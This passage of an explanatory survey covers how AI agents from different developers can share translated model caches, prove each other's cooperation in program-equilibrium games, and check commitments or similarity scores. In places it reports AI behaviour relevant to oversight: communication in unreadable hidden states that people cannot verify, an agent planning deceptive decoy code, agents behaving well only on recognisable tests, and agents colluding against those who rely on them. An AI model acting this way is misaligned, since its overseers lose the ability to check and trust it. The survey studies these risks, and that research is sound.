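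Kvedaras and Rasymas found two ways to supply the table. If both models have tables of the same shape, the translator copies the sender's table and applies a correction. If the sender has no such table, the translator predicts the input the receiver's layer would have received for each token, and the layer builds its own table from these predictions.

They tested the first method on Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, with 950 training conversations. After a 64,000-token conversation, Qwen3.8 began its answer in 0.3 seconds, compared with 14.9 seconds when it had to reread the conversation. This 46.8-fold speed-up is relative to rereading the conversation, not to reading a short text message. On nearly every test, both models did as well as if they had read the text themselves.

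The second method was harder. When Kimi-VL, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed its compressed cache to Kimi-Linear, which has a different architecture, Kimi-Linear recalled a six-digit access code in only 9 of 100 trials, though it usually got more than half the digits right. Recovering each token's exact identity from the sender's first layer raised recall to 99 of 100. Answers in conversation still received lower ratings than Kimi-Linear's own. The models in each pair share a developer and a tokenizer, so the study covers differences in architecture but not in vocabulary.

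### Translation with fewer matched examples

Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoid training a translator for every pair of models. Each model describes an item by its similarity to a fixed set of anchors instead of by the model's own coordinates. Suppose two models represent words as arrows on a flat surface, and the anchors are "cat" and "lorry".

| | "Cat" | "Lorry" | "Dog" | Coordinates of "dog" | Similarity of "dog" to the two anchors |
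|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model 1** | 0° | 90° | 20° | (0.94, 0.34) | (0.94, 0.34) |
| **Model 2** | 50° | 140° | 70° | (0.34, 0.94) | (0.94, 0.34) |

The second model's space is rotated by 50 degrees relative to the first, so "dog" has different coordinates in the two models. The cosine similarities between "dog" and the anchors are the same in both. This holds for any rotation, but if the second space were also stretched in one direction, the angles would change. The receiving component also has to learn to work with similarities, which an ordinary language model does not do, and both developers still have to agree on the anchors.

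*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, by Jha and colleagues, removes the need for paired examples. Its method starts with two collections of text embeddings, each a single list of numbers for a whole passage, from two models that read different texts. It learns translations that resemble the second model's own embeddings, return to the original when translated back, and preserve the distances between passages. This comes closest to translating between models with no common representation established beforehand, provided that their embeddings share enough structure. But a passage embedding contains much less to translate than a cache, which holds keys and values for every token in every layer.

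### What strangers would need

Training most cache translators requires running both models on the same texts, reading their internal states and calculating how each change to the translator affects the receiver's answers. This is impossible when a company offers its model only through a service that returns text. Agent2Agent also hides an agent's memory from its partners. Chen and colleagues must train a new translator for every new pair of models, so an agent cannot use one with a partner it has just met.

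Vision Wormhole requires less from developers, because each could train a codec alone without showing anyone else the model. They would still have to agree on the anchor texts, the reference model and the size of a message, much as network engineers would have to agree on a reference lexicon. They would share a collection of examples instead of a vocabulary, and developers who can arrange that could usually also agree on a format for text.

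### Errors that nobody can read

*The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can read and verify text directly, whereas the individual numbers in a hidden state have no straightforward meaning. When the two Grok-3 agents in the maze mixed up their coordinates, for example, anyone who read the transcript could find the mistake.

Developers therefore judge a translated cache by its effects. They often measure the KL divergence between the receiver's predictions from the translated cache and its predictions from the text itself. This measure can miss serious failures. In one test by Kvedaras and Rasymas, two translators had similar divergences (0.063 and 0.078), but the receiver recalled a hidden code in 86% of trials with the first translator and 13% with the second.

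A cache can also transfer the sender's tendencies to the receiver. Qwen3.5 never refused to repeat an access code when it read the text itself, but when it continued from Qwen3.8's translated cache, it refused in 6 of 100 trials, calling the code sensitive. Neither the divergence nor the usual accuracy tests revealed the change. A refusal is visible in the answer, but a subtler preference might pass from one developer's agent to another's without anyone noticing, which would matter most where their goals conflict.

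Errors accumulate when agents translate the same material repeatedly. In conversations where the two Kimi models took turns and retranslated the whole history each time, 26% of replies on the fifth turn contained the correct answer, compared with 70% when the models reread the text. Translating each part once prevented most of the loss.

Researchers can study an unreadable message by changing it and measuring the effect on the receiver. Du and colleagues replaced the hidden states for one task with those from another, and a Llama receiver's success rate on familiar tasks fell from 70.7% to 65.0%. The drop showed that the receiver was using the content of the hidden states, but not which part of it.

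A cache can also reveal the text it was computed from. Using a simple calculation, Kvedaras and Rasymas could usually recover more than half of the original tokens from a single layer, and all of them from Kimi-VL's first layer. An agent that sends its cache may therefore reveal its private instructions to its partner. Yet the people responsible for the two agents still cannot tell what one has led the other to conclude. The sender could attach an English summary, but these people would have no easy way to check it against the cache.

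## Cooperating on proof of what the partner's code will do

Two agents can use a common language or a translated internal state to understand each other better, but one may still betray the other if it would gain by doing so. If the agents are programs that can read each other's code, each may be able to prove beforehand that the other will cooperate. Such a proof can be possible even if the programs differ in design, programming language and mathematical axioms.

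### The Prisoner's Dilemma with readable code

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives the Prisoner's Dilemma the same payoffs as the earlier example of two programmers deciding whether to open their disks. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
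| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Since defecting always gains an agent one point, two agents that choose separately get 1 each instead of 3.

In the version with readable code, each developer submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then cooperates or defects. The programs play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

Tennenholtz analysed a program in 2004 that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies of this program form a program equilibrium because each gets 3, while a developer who switched to any other program would meet defection and get at most 1.

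Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A developer could include a list of other acceptable programs, but Barasz and colleagues object that someone would have to choose those programs in advance, so an agent that meets strangers has to judge them by what their code does.

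### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for the proof in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. A developer can encode any program as a number and any claim about its behaviour as a claim about numbers, so the same axioms work for programs in C++, Python or any other language.

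FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its partner cooperates too, so no partner can exploit it as long as PA proves only true statements.

When two FairBots meet, both cooperate. This outcome is harder to predict, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so one might expect both searches for a proof to fail and both programs to defect. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report that about 95% of some 100 graduate students and faculty in computer science expected defection.

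### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □*P* mean "PA proves *P*". The theorem concerns statements that would be true if PA proved them:

If PA proves □*P* → *P*, then PA proves *P*.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □*P* → *P* only if it can also prove *P* itself. This is surprising because □*P* → *P* means only that *P* is true if PA proves it, which seems harmless.

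Suppose that two developers write FairBot differently. Let *A* be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof has four steps:

1. By the programs' code, □*B* → *A* and □*A* → *B*, since each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does.
2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" provides a proof of each part, so □(*A* ∧ *B*) → □*A* ∧ □*B*.
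3. Together, these give □(*A* ∧ *B*) → *A* ∧ *B*.
4. PA can prove step 3, so by Löb's theorem it proves *A* ∧ *B*.

A proof that both programs cooperate therefore exists, and each program finds it and cooperates. The argument does not require the two programs to have similar source code.

Löb's theorem avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "If PA proves this sentence, then both programs cooperate". Suppose PA proves Ψ. PA can check that proof, so it also proves that PA proves Ψ. Combining the two, PA proves that both programs cooperate, and the programs act on that proof by cooperating. So if PA proves Ψ, both programs cooperate. This is what Ψ says, and the reasoning that led to it is a proof in PA. PA therefore proves Ψ, and both programs cooperate.

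The same argument can also lead to defection. Critch and colleagues consider a program called CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems more generous than FairBot because it cooperates when it finds no proof. They defect because a proof that both defect would cause both to do so. The outcome depends on which action a program takes when it finds a proof.

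### Different and incompatible axioms

The two FairBots do not even need the same formal system, meaning the set of axioms and rules in which a program looks for proofs. According to Barasz and colleagues, it is enough that there is some common system *S* with three properties:

- Löb's theorem holds for *S*.
- Each program's own system can prove everything that *S* can.
- *S* can prove that this is so.

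Let □<sub>1</sub> and □<sub>2</sub> stand for proof in the first and second program's systems, and □<sub>*S*</sub> for proof in the common one. The code now gives □<sub>1</sub>*B* → *A* and □<sub>2</sub>*A* → *B*. Any proof in *S* is also available in both programs' systems, so

□<sub>*S*</sub>(*A* ∧ *B*) → □<sub>1</sub>*B* ∧ □<sub>2</sub>*A* → *A* ∧ *B*

Löb's theorem, applied to *S*, shows that *S* proves *A* ∧ *B*. Each program can then find a proof in its own system, so both cooperate.

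The systems may even contradict each other. In Barasz and colleagues' example, one FairBot uses PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. The other uses PA with the extra axiom that PA is inconsistent. No consistent system could contain both axioms, but both systems contain PA, which is all the proof of cooperation needs. Two agents can therefore disagree about mathematics and still cooperate if they agree on the small part of it that the proof uses.

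The common system ensures cooperation, but each program's protection from other partners depends on its own axioms. Consider a partner that searches for a contradiction in PA, cooperates if it finds one, and counts as defecting if it never stops. A FairBot with the axiom that PA is inconsistent would prove that this partner cooperates, but if PA is consistent, the partner never stops and so defects. A partner that always finishes could not exploit the FairBot in this way, because PA can prove the result of any finite run, and a consistent system that includes PA cannot also prove the opposite.

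### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could have had 4. PrudentBot, another program that Barasz and colleagues designed, takes the extra point. It cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- in PA, that its partner cooperates with it
- in PA+1, that its partner defects against a program that always defects

A partner that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and no partner can exploit it.

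The second test needs the stronger system because it involves proving that a search for a proof fails. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates. To show that no such proof exists, PrudentBot has to assume that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has it as an axiom. If PrudentBot used only PA for both tests, it could not cooperate with itself.

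### Proofs of limited length

A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs. Critch therefore gave FairBot a limit of *k* characters per proof and proved a version of Löb's theorem for such limits. If *k* is large enough, two of these FairBots cooperate.

Critch extended the result to any two "fair" programs. A program is fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof of its partner's cooperation within its limit plus an allowance that grows with the length of the partner's code. Two fair programs cooperate if both limits are high enough, even if the limits differ and the programs' developers worked independently.

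The limit has to be fairly large. Ten characters are too few to prove even that a one-line program will always defect. Critch and colleagues consider a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, more than enough.

Finding a proof can take far longer than reading one. A program that tries every possible text in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. An alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10<sup>170</sup> texts of 100 characters. Critch and colleagues note that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. If both programs try the known proof of cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. But the details of the proof depend on how each developer wrote the program, so there is a trade-off between speed and the variety of partners that a program can recognise.

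PrudentBot is harder to adapt because, when proof length is limited, it has to find a short proof that another program's search fails. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, show why it cannot count on finding one. A program could search for a proof of at most *k* characters that it will defect against a copy of itself, then cooperate if it finds one and defect if it doesn't.

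The program cannot find a proof that it defects, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be false. So its search fails and it defects. A proof that the search fails would also show that the program defects, so the program would have found it if it fit within the search's length limit. Proving that a search fails can therefore take more characters than the limit allows. How many more is an open question in logic, and the outcomes of some pairs of programs depend on the answer.

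### Simulating the partner

A program can also run its partner's code to see what the partner will do. Two programs that both do this would simulate each other forever, so one must sometimes stop simulating. With a small probability ε, Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it runs its partner's program, with itself as the partner, and copies the action that program chooses.

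When two such programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each run has a probability ε of cooperating unconditionally, which ends the chain. With ε = 0.1, the chain contains ten runs on average. The last run cooperates, and each earlier run copies the move of the one it simulated, so both programs always cooperate.

The unconditional cooperation creates an opening for defectors, but a small one. A partner that always defects gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise:

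4ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε

With ε = 0.1, an agent that defects gets 1.3, much less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. Defecting is better only if ε is above two thirds.

Simulation is harder with more players. In a three-player game, each program might simulate both of the others, so each simulation adds 2 − 2ε more on average. With ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the number keeps growing. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to run. They prove that without shared randomness, simulation cannot support every outcome that Tennenholtz's fragile comparison of texts can. Shared randomness can therefore be useful common ground when there are more than two players.

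### Four designs that work together

Cross-play between agents from different algorithms often fails, so developers who choose different ways of securing cooperation might expect trouble. Oesterheld examined four programs:

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| FairBot | It can prove that its partner cooperates |
| CIMCIC | It can prove that if it cooperates, its partner does too |
| PrudentBot | It can prove that its partner cooperates with it, and that its partner is likely enough to defect against a constant defector |
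| ε-grounded FairBot | Always with probability ε, and otherwise if its partner cooperates in the simulation |

Oesterheld proved that any two of these programs cooperate and form a program equilibrium, provided PrudentBot's settings meet one condition. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself isn't compatible with any of them.

FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other even though their methods are so different. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulating program does. If FairBot cooperates, so does the simulating program, because it either copies FairBot or cooperates anyway. So if there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that it cooperates, so FairBot cooperates too.

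The exception arises because the simulating program sometimes cooperates with a constant defector. For example, if it cooperates unconditionally 10% of the time, it defects against a constant defector with probability 0.9. If PrudentBot requires proof that this probability is at least 0.95, it finds none and defects. The simulating program copies this defection 90% of the time, so PrudentBot averages 1.3 and the simulating program averages 0.9. If PrudentBot requires only 0.9, both cooperate and get 3.

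Developers who use these two designs therefore have to choose compatible tolerances. In general, PrudentBot's required probability must be no higher than 1 − ε. The developers can meet this condition without agreeing on exact numbers.

### What the programs still have in common

These programs do not need to share a history, architecture or programming language. They also do not need to know each other's payoffs, which do not appear in any of the four rules. But they must have three kinds of things in common.

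Each program must be able to read the code its partner will run. The developers also have to agree on what that code does. For example, `7 / 2` gives 3 in C++ but 3.5 in Python 3. If a program's choice depends on the result, a partner that applies the wrong language's rules may prove that the program cooperates when it defects.

The third requirement is that both developers use the same labels for the actions. Suppose one developer uses "cooperate" to mean opening a disk, and the other uses it to mean keeping the disk closed. Both write FairBot correctly in their own terms. But the second developer's program opens its disk unless it can prove that its partner will keep its own closed, which makes it CUPOD in the first developer's terms.

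Critch and colleagues guessed what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD but left the proof open. Duclaux and colleagues proved it for a formal system in which the names of the two actions are interchangeable. Swapping the names turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. Since no partner can exploit FairBot, FairBot must defect and CUPOD must cooperate. The developer with the reversed labels gets 0 and the other gets 4, although both intended to cooperate.

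### When the partner is a neural network

The most serious practical objection is that many AI agents are large neural networks rather than short programs, and Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about such a network's output may be difficult or impossible. They favour simulation because it requires only running the network. But the agent needs a copy of its partner's network and enough computing power to run it.

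Critch and colleagues suggest that agents that form beliefs without logical proof might behave similarly if they can reason about how they and others reach those beliefs. This remains a conjecture, but they did prove a result about a program that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its partner cooperates with probability at least *q*. When two of these programs meet, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, which is 0.9 if *q* is 0.95. Proofs about probabilities can therefore support cooperation, but an agent still has to find them.

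Another reply is that a network can write a short program and let that program make the choice. FairBot rewards this, because it defects against any partner whose cooperation it cannot verify. A partner that cooperates gets 3 if its code is clear enough for FairBot to verify this, and 0 otherwise.

### Programs written by language models

Language models can now write such programs and read those of others. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand strategic code. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced the meaningful names in the code with random strings. Models did worse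 on programs that make random choices.

An accuracy of 88% is far from proof, especially if the partner is trying to mislead whoever reads its code. In another experiment, the researchers told some agents that they could use their code to deceive their opponents. One planned to hide a search through its opponent's possible moves behind a decoy function and comments describing a simple rule, but its finished program left out the decoy function. Misleading names and comments might fool a language model, but they don't affect a proof, which depends only on what the code does.

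Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested whether independently written programs can recognise each other as similar. Two copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program that compares its partner's code with its own but does not require an exact match. In ten runs of 20 rounds each, these programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After both cooperated in a round, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

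These results show that programs can cooperate without having identical code, but not that reading each other's code caused them to cooperate. The programs could also see their partner's past moves, which can be enough to sustain cooperation in repeated games but don't exist in a game played only once. In the researchers' other experiments, agents using the model Kimi K2 wrote ten successive versions of their programs, which analysed their partner's current code most in the first version and much less afterwards. Both programs in each pair also came from the same model, and none of the experiments used formal proofs.

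Language models have made more progress with writing the proofs. Duclaux and colleagues used agents built on Anthropic's Claude models to write most of a 159,000-line library in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The library proves what happens in many pairings of these programs, which include FairBot and CUPOD. The researchers worked out each outcome by proving theorems about the programs, because running the programs' searches would take too long.

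### Other equilibria

Even if proofs are available, program equilibrium does not guarantee cooperation. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because a developer who switches to another program still faces a partner that defects, and so gains nothing. Tennenholtz proved that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria, including unequal ones.

For example, a developer could submit a program that cooperates only 80% of the time, and only with a partner that it can prove always cooperates. A partner that cooperates on these terms averages 2.4, which is better than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, while the developer's program averages 3.2. FairBot would defect because it could not prove that this program will cooperate, so both would defect and get 1. Oesterheld's four designs avoid this problem because they are all designed for full cooperation on both sides.

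Duclaux and colleagues offer some evidence that agents would settle on cooperation. They simulated populations of eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs are all one point lower than those above, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Programs that scored above the average became more common. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. FairBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium. The share of populations reaching full cooperation could instead be 95.9%, depending on the answer to the open question about proof length.

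The result depends partly on the choice of programs. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. In these simulations, every program could read its partner's code in full. When programs had too little information about each other, no population reached full cooperation. None of the simulations included developers who disagreed about the labels for the actions.

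## Verifying a partner whose code cannot be read

FairBot can cooperate safely with a stranger because it reads the stranger's code. But a company may keep its agent's code secret, and nobody can yet read a large neural network the way a programmer reads a short program. An agent that can't read its partner's code can still compare the partner's messages with later events, use partial evidence about how the partner decides, or rely on a third party.

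### Messages that depend on private beliefs

Designers of agent languages faced this problem in the 1990s. Under the rules of FIPA-ACL, an agent may inform another that a flight is full only if it believes this. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, asked how a tester could determine whether a program follows such a rule. A tester could easily check the format of the program's messages, but checking its beliefs was much harder because there was no accepted way to tell which beliefs a program has. One airline's agent might keep a table of free seats, while another's might be a neural network with no identifiable entry for the flight.

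Wooldridge's solution replaces belief with a definition of knowledge that applies to any program. A program knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible situation where the program has its current internal state. Suppose one of its variables equals 0 only when the flight is full. If the variable is now 0, the program knows the flight is full, whatever the programmer called the variable. This gives the rule a precise meaning across different designs, but a tester cannot apply it without access to the program itself.

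Singh argued in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that even full details of how an agent is built would not settle what it believes and intends, because existing theories allow more than one answer. Singh also considered private beliefs a poor basis for communication because communication is public. A raised hand at an auction counts as a bid even if the person did not mean to bid, and clicking "submit" in an online shop authorises a charge whatever the customer was thinking.

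### Public commitments

Singh therefore defined messages by the commitments they create. A commitment has a debtor who makes it, a creditor who receives it, a condition the debtor is responsible for, and a context, which is the group or institution whose rules apply. An agent that sends an "inform" message commits to the content being true, and an agent that sends a "promise" commits to making the content true. Both messages also commit the sender to sincerity, but Singh accepted that agents in an open system cannot reliably check it.

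Suppose that a seller's agent offers a buyer's agent a camera on an online marketplace. If the buyer pays $200 by Monday, the camera will arrive by Friday. Anyone with access to the records can follow the seller's commitment:

| Observable event | Effect on the seller's commitment |
|---|---|
| The marketplace logs the offer | It comes into existence, on condition of payment |
| Monday passes without a payment | It lapses, and nobody is at fault |
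| The bank confirms payment by Monday | It becomes unconditional |
| The courier records delivery by Friday | The seller has fulfilled it |
| Friday passes without a delivery | The seller has violated it |
| The seller cancels after payment | The marketplace's rules replace it with a duty to refund |

The last row is what Singh calls a metacommitment, a commitment about other commitments. Filling in the table doesn't require knowing how either agent works, and either agent could keep the record itself.

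Without the deadline, no finite record could prove a breach. In Singh's logic, a promise means that its content will eventually become true, and the camera might still arrive tomorrow.

The two agents still have to accept the same log, bank and courier as sources of evidence, and agree on a description of the camera. If they disagree about what counts as a sedan, they will also disagree about whether a car rental firm has delivered one.

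In some systems, agents can check a message as soon as it arrives. In *G2CP* (Ben Khaled and Monticolo, 2026), language-model agents for industrial maintenance communicate through operations on a shared knowledge graph, a database of objects and the links between them. An agent asks its partner to follow the "addressed by" link from bearing B-4521, for example, rather than asking for "the repair procedure". The partner commits to running this operation and returning the result, which the first agent can check by rerunning the operation. Four of the seven message types have a check of this kind.

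These checks depend on a great deal of common ground, because all the agents use one graph whose builders have already decided which names refer to the same object. Repeating an operation also shows only that an answer matches the graph, so a wrong answer passes if the graph links the bearing to the wrong procedure.

### Cooperating on a single number

When agents play a game only once, a record of broken commitments comes too late to help them. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues showed in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) that agents can cooperate in such a game if, before acting, each receives a single number measuring how much its partner's policy differs from its own.

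In their main example, Alice and Bob play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. Each developer chooses a threshold for their agent. Each agent observes the true difference between the two thresholds plus its own random error, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The agent cooperates if the observed difference is no greater than its own threshold.

If both thresholds are 1, neither agent ever observes a difference above 1, so both always cooperate. Suppose that Bob's developer lowers his threshold to 0.8 so that he defects more often. The true difference is now 0.2. Bob defects whenever his error exceeds 0.6, which happens 40% of the time, and Alice defects whenever hers exceeds 0.8, which happens 20% of the time. With these payoffs, a partner's cooperation is always worth 3 points and one's own defection is always worth 1, so Bob averages

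3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.8

He would have earned 3 if his developer had left the threshold alone.

However, the agents need matching thresholds. Any threshold above 0 and up to 1 gives an equilibrium if both developers choose it, and mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If Alice's developer chooses 1 and Bob's chooses 0.6, Alice cooperates 60% of the time and Bob only 20%. Alice then averages 1 point, no more than from mutual defection, while Bob averages 2.6. Developers may therefore have to agree on a threshold in advance.

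Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a single number measuring how different two agents are can, if the measure is suitably chosen, support every cooperative outcome that full access to the partner's code can. Some of these outcomes heavily favor one player. They also proved that in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best equilibria give both players the same payoff if the measure meets a few natural conditions. One condition is that no policy may count as more similar to an agent than an exact copy of that agent.

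They then tested neural networks on a more complex version of the game, in which full cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection −5. Networks that only learned to respond to each other generally ended up defecting. The researchers then added an earlier training stage, in which each network learned to cooperate with copies of itself and do its best against random partners. In 26 of 28 runs, pairs of these networks settled on partial cooperation, and the average score over all the runs was about −2.8.

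The experiment measured difference by comparing the two networks' outputs for the same inputs. If agents take different kinds of input or produce different kinds of output, these would first need to be translated into a common form. Even then, two agents willing to cooperate might look dissimilar because their designs differ. The method therefore suits agents from the same developer better than agents from different developers.

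Both agents also need a good reason to trust the similarity score. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar each was to its partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.

The researchers then told five of the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about a partner. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised that the score was meaningless, but sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. Anyone who can send such models a made-up number could therefore exploit them.

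Models that judged the similarity for themselves were not much more reliable. Their answers to a set of very difficult exam questions often differed, but they still rated themselves as highly similar after reading each other's answers and explanations.

### How accurate a signal has to be

Suppose each agent receives a signal about whether its partner is a conditional cooperator, meaning an agent that cooperates if its own signal indicates that its partner is also a conditional cooperator. Each signal is correct with probability *p*, independently of the other.

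When two conditional cooperators meet, each cooperates with probability *p*. Each earns 3 points whenever the partner cooperates and 1 point whenever it defects itself, so its average is

3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1

An agent that always defects earns 4 if the conditional cooperator misidentifies it and 1 otherwise:

4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*

Conditional cooperation does at least as well as defection if 2*p* + 1 ≥ 4 − 3*p*, or *p* ≥ 0.6.

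| Accuracy of the signal | Conditional cooperation | Always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.0 |

An accuracy of 60% is enough only if the partner is certain to be a conditional cooperator. Against a constant defector, a conditional cooperator averages *p*, while another defector gets 1. Conditional cooperation is therefore worthwhile at 80% accuracy if at least one partner in six is a conditional cooperator, and at 70% accuracy if at least three in eight are.

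The calculation also assumes that an agent cannot defect and still look like a conditional cooperator. An agent that managed this would earn 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is always more than 2*p* + 1. With 80% accuracy, it would average 3.4 instead of 2.6.

### Beliefs about the partner's program

Duclaux and colleagues proved a general form of this last point. In their model, a program receives a belief about its partner instead of the partner's code. The belief gives a probability to each program that the partner might be. A fixed rule, the transparency map, determines which belief each partner produces. The agents learn nothing about each other if every program produces the same belief, while beliefs that always identify the partner with certainty reduce the model to the setting where agents can read each other's code.

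An agent has undetectable deviations if it can always switch to a program that produces the same belief in its partner but takes whatever action the agent wants. A theorem states that if both agents have undetectable deviations, the program equilibria in which neither developer randomises have exactly the same outcomes as the equilibria of the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both agents defect. Information about a partner's developer, size or writing style therefore does not support cooperation if the partner could change its action without changing that information.

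The theorem also applies to testing. If Alice can observe Bob only on a set of test questions, Bob can behave well on those and defect everywhere else. Tests deter him only if he cannot tell them apart from real interactions.

Duclaux and colleagues adapt FairBot to use beliefs by giving it a required probability, which they call its caution. The program adds up the probabilities of all the possible partners that it can prove would cooperate with it if they knew exactly which program they faced. It cooperates if the total reaches the required probability. Suppose it requires 0.8 and assigns a probability of 0.8 to another FairBot and 0.2 to a constant defector. It cooperates, and gets nothing if the partner turns out to be the defector. Unlike the original FairBot, this version can be exploited.

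The researchers repeated their population simulations with eight such programs. They defined transparency as the share of uncertainty about the partner's identity that the belief removes, and raised it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. In one series, where programs required a probability of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

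More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate. With a required probability of 0.5, cooperation began at a transparency of 0.14 when the beliefs reflected how similarly programs behaved, and at 0.07 when they reflected how similar the code looked. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency. Below these thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

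These thresholds assume one answer to the open question about proof length. If the other answer is correct, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but there is no single level of transparency above which it always occurs.

The Lean library that accompanies the paper also covers these programs, with either a machine-checked theorem about how each one acts or an explicit statement of what remains open. A reader has to trust ten definitions, an existing library of mathematical logic and Lean itself, but not the language models that wrote most of the proofs. The theorems do not cover the findings about populations, which come from simulation.

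All the programs also know the list of all eight possible partners, and their beliefs follow from the partner's true program. An agent that meets a stranger has no such list and may receive misleading evidence. More transparency is not always desirable, since it can help agents collude against the people who rely on them to check each other.

### Mediators and checks on outcomes

Agents that know too little about each other may still trust the same mediator, a third party that acts for any agent that chooses to delegate its move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator could announce that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for the delegating agent if only one does.

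If Bob delegates, Alice gets 3 by delegating and at most 1 by acting for herself. If Bob acts for himself and Alice delegates, the mediator defects for her, which is her best reply to either of his moves. So neither Alice nor Bob ever does worse by delegating. Neither has to know anything about how the other works, but both have to trust the mediator to correctly identify who has delegated and to follow its rule.

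A third party can also leave the decisions to the agents and check the outcome. Suppose that each agent pays a deposit *d*, which it loses if an inspector concludes that it defected. The inspector catches a defector with probability *r* and wrongly accuses a cooperator with probability *f*. Defecting always gains 1 point in this game, so cooperation pays if

(*r* − *f*)*d* > 1

With *r* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1 and a deposit of 2 points, an agent that defects loses an extra 1.6 points on average, which is enough to deter defection. A larger deposit can make up for a less accurate inspector, but not for one that accuses cooperators as often as defectors.

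In the camera sale, the marketplace could hold the buyer's money until the courier records delivery. That protects the buyer from a seller that never sends the camera, but not from one that sends a box of stones, unless someone checks the contents before the marketplace releases the money.

| Arrangement | What the third party needs | What both agents have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | A way to compare the two policies | The measure, and that nobody has falsified it |
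| Mediator | Power to act for agents that delegate | The mediator's rule and its use of the action labels |
| Outcome check | Evidence of what happened, and control of the deposits | The evidence, the definition of a breach and the penalty |

Kundu and colleagues compared similarity scores with results from *CoopEval* (2026), which tests ways of getting language models to cooperate. Contracts worked best. Similarity scores based on the models' answers to questions about morality or personality came second, slightly ahead of mediation, and recovered about 72% of the possible gains from cooperation. Scores based on the difficult exam questions produced almost no cooperation. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models.

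### Plans that no agent fully understands

Even honest agents may be unable to check a result if they lack the concepts to describe it. Amornbunchornvej (2026), in *Collective Counterfactual Planning*, gives the example of a house that an architect, an electrician and a plumber build together, although none of them understands the whole project. In the paper's mathematical model, a situation is a point in a space with several dimensions, and each agent can represent only some of them. Let *P*<sub>*i*</sub>*x* be the part of situation *x* that agent *i* can represent. The agent is qualified to verify a requirement if, for all situations *x* and *y*,

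*P*<sub>*i*</sub>*x* = *P*<sub>*i*</sub>*y* implies that *x* and *y* both meet the requirement or both fail it

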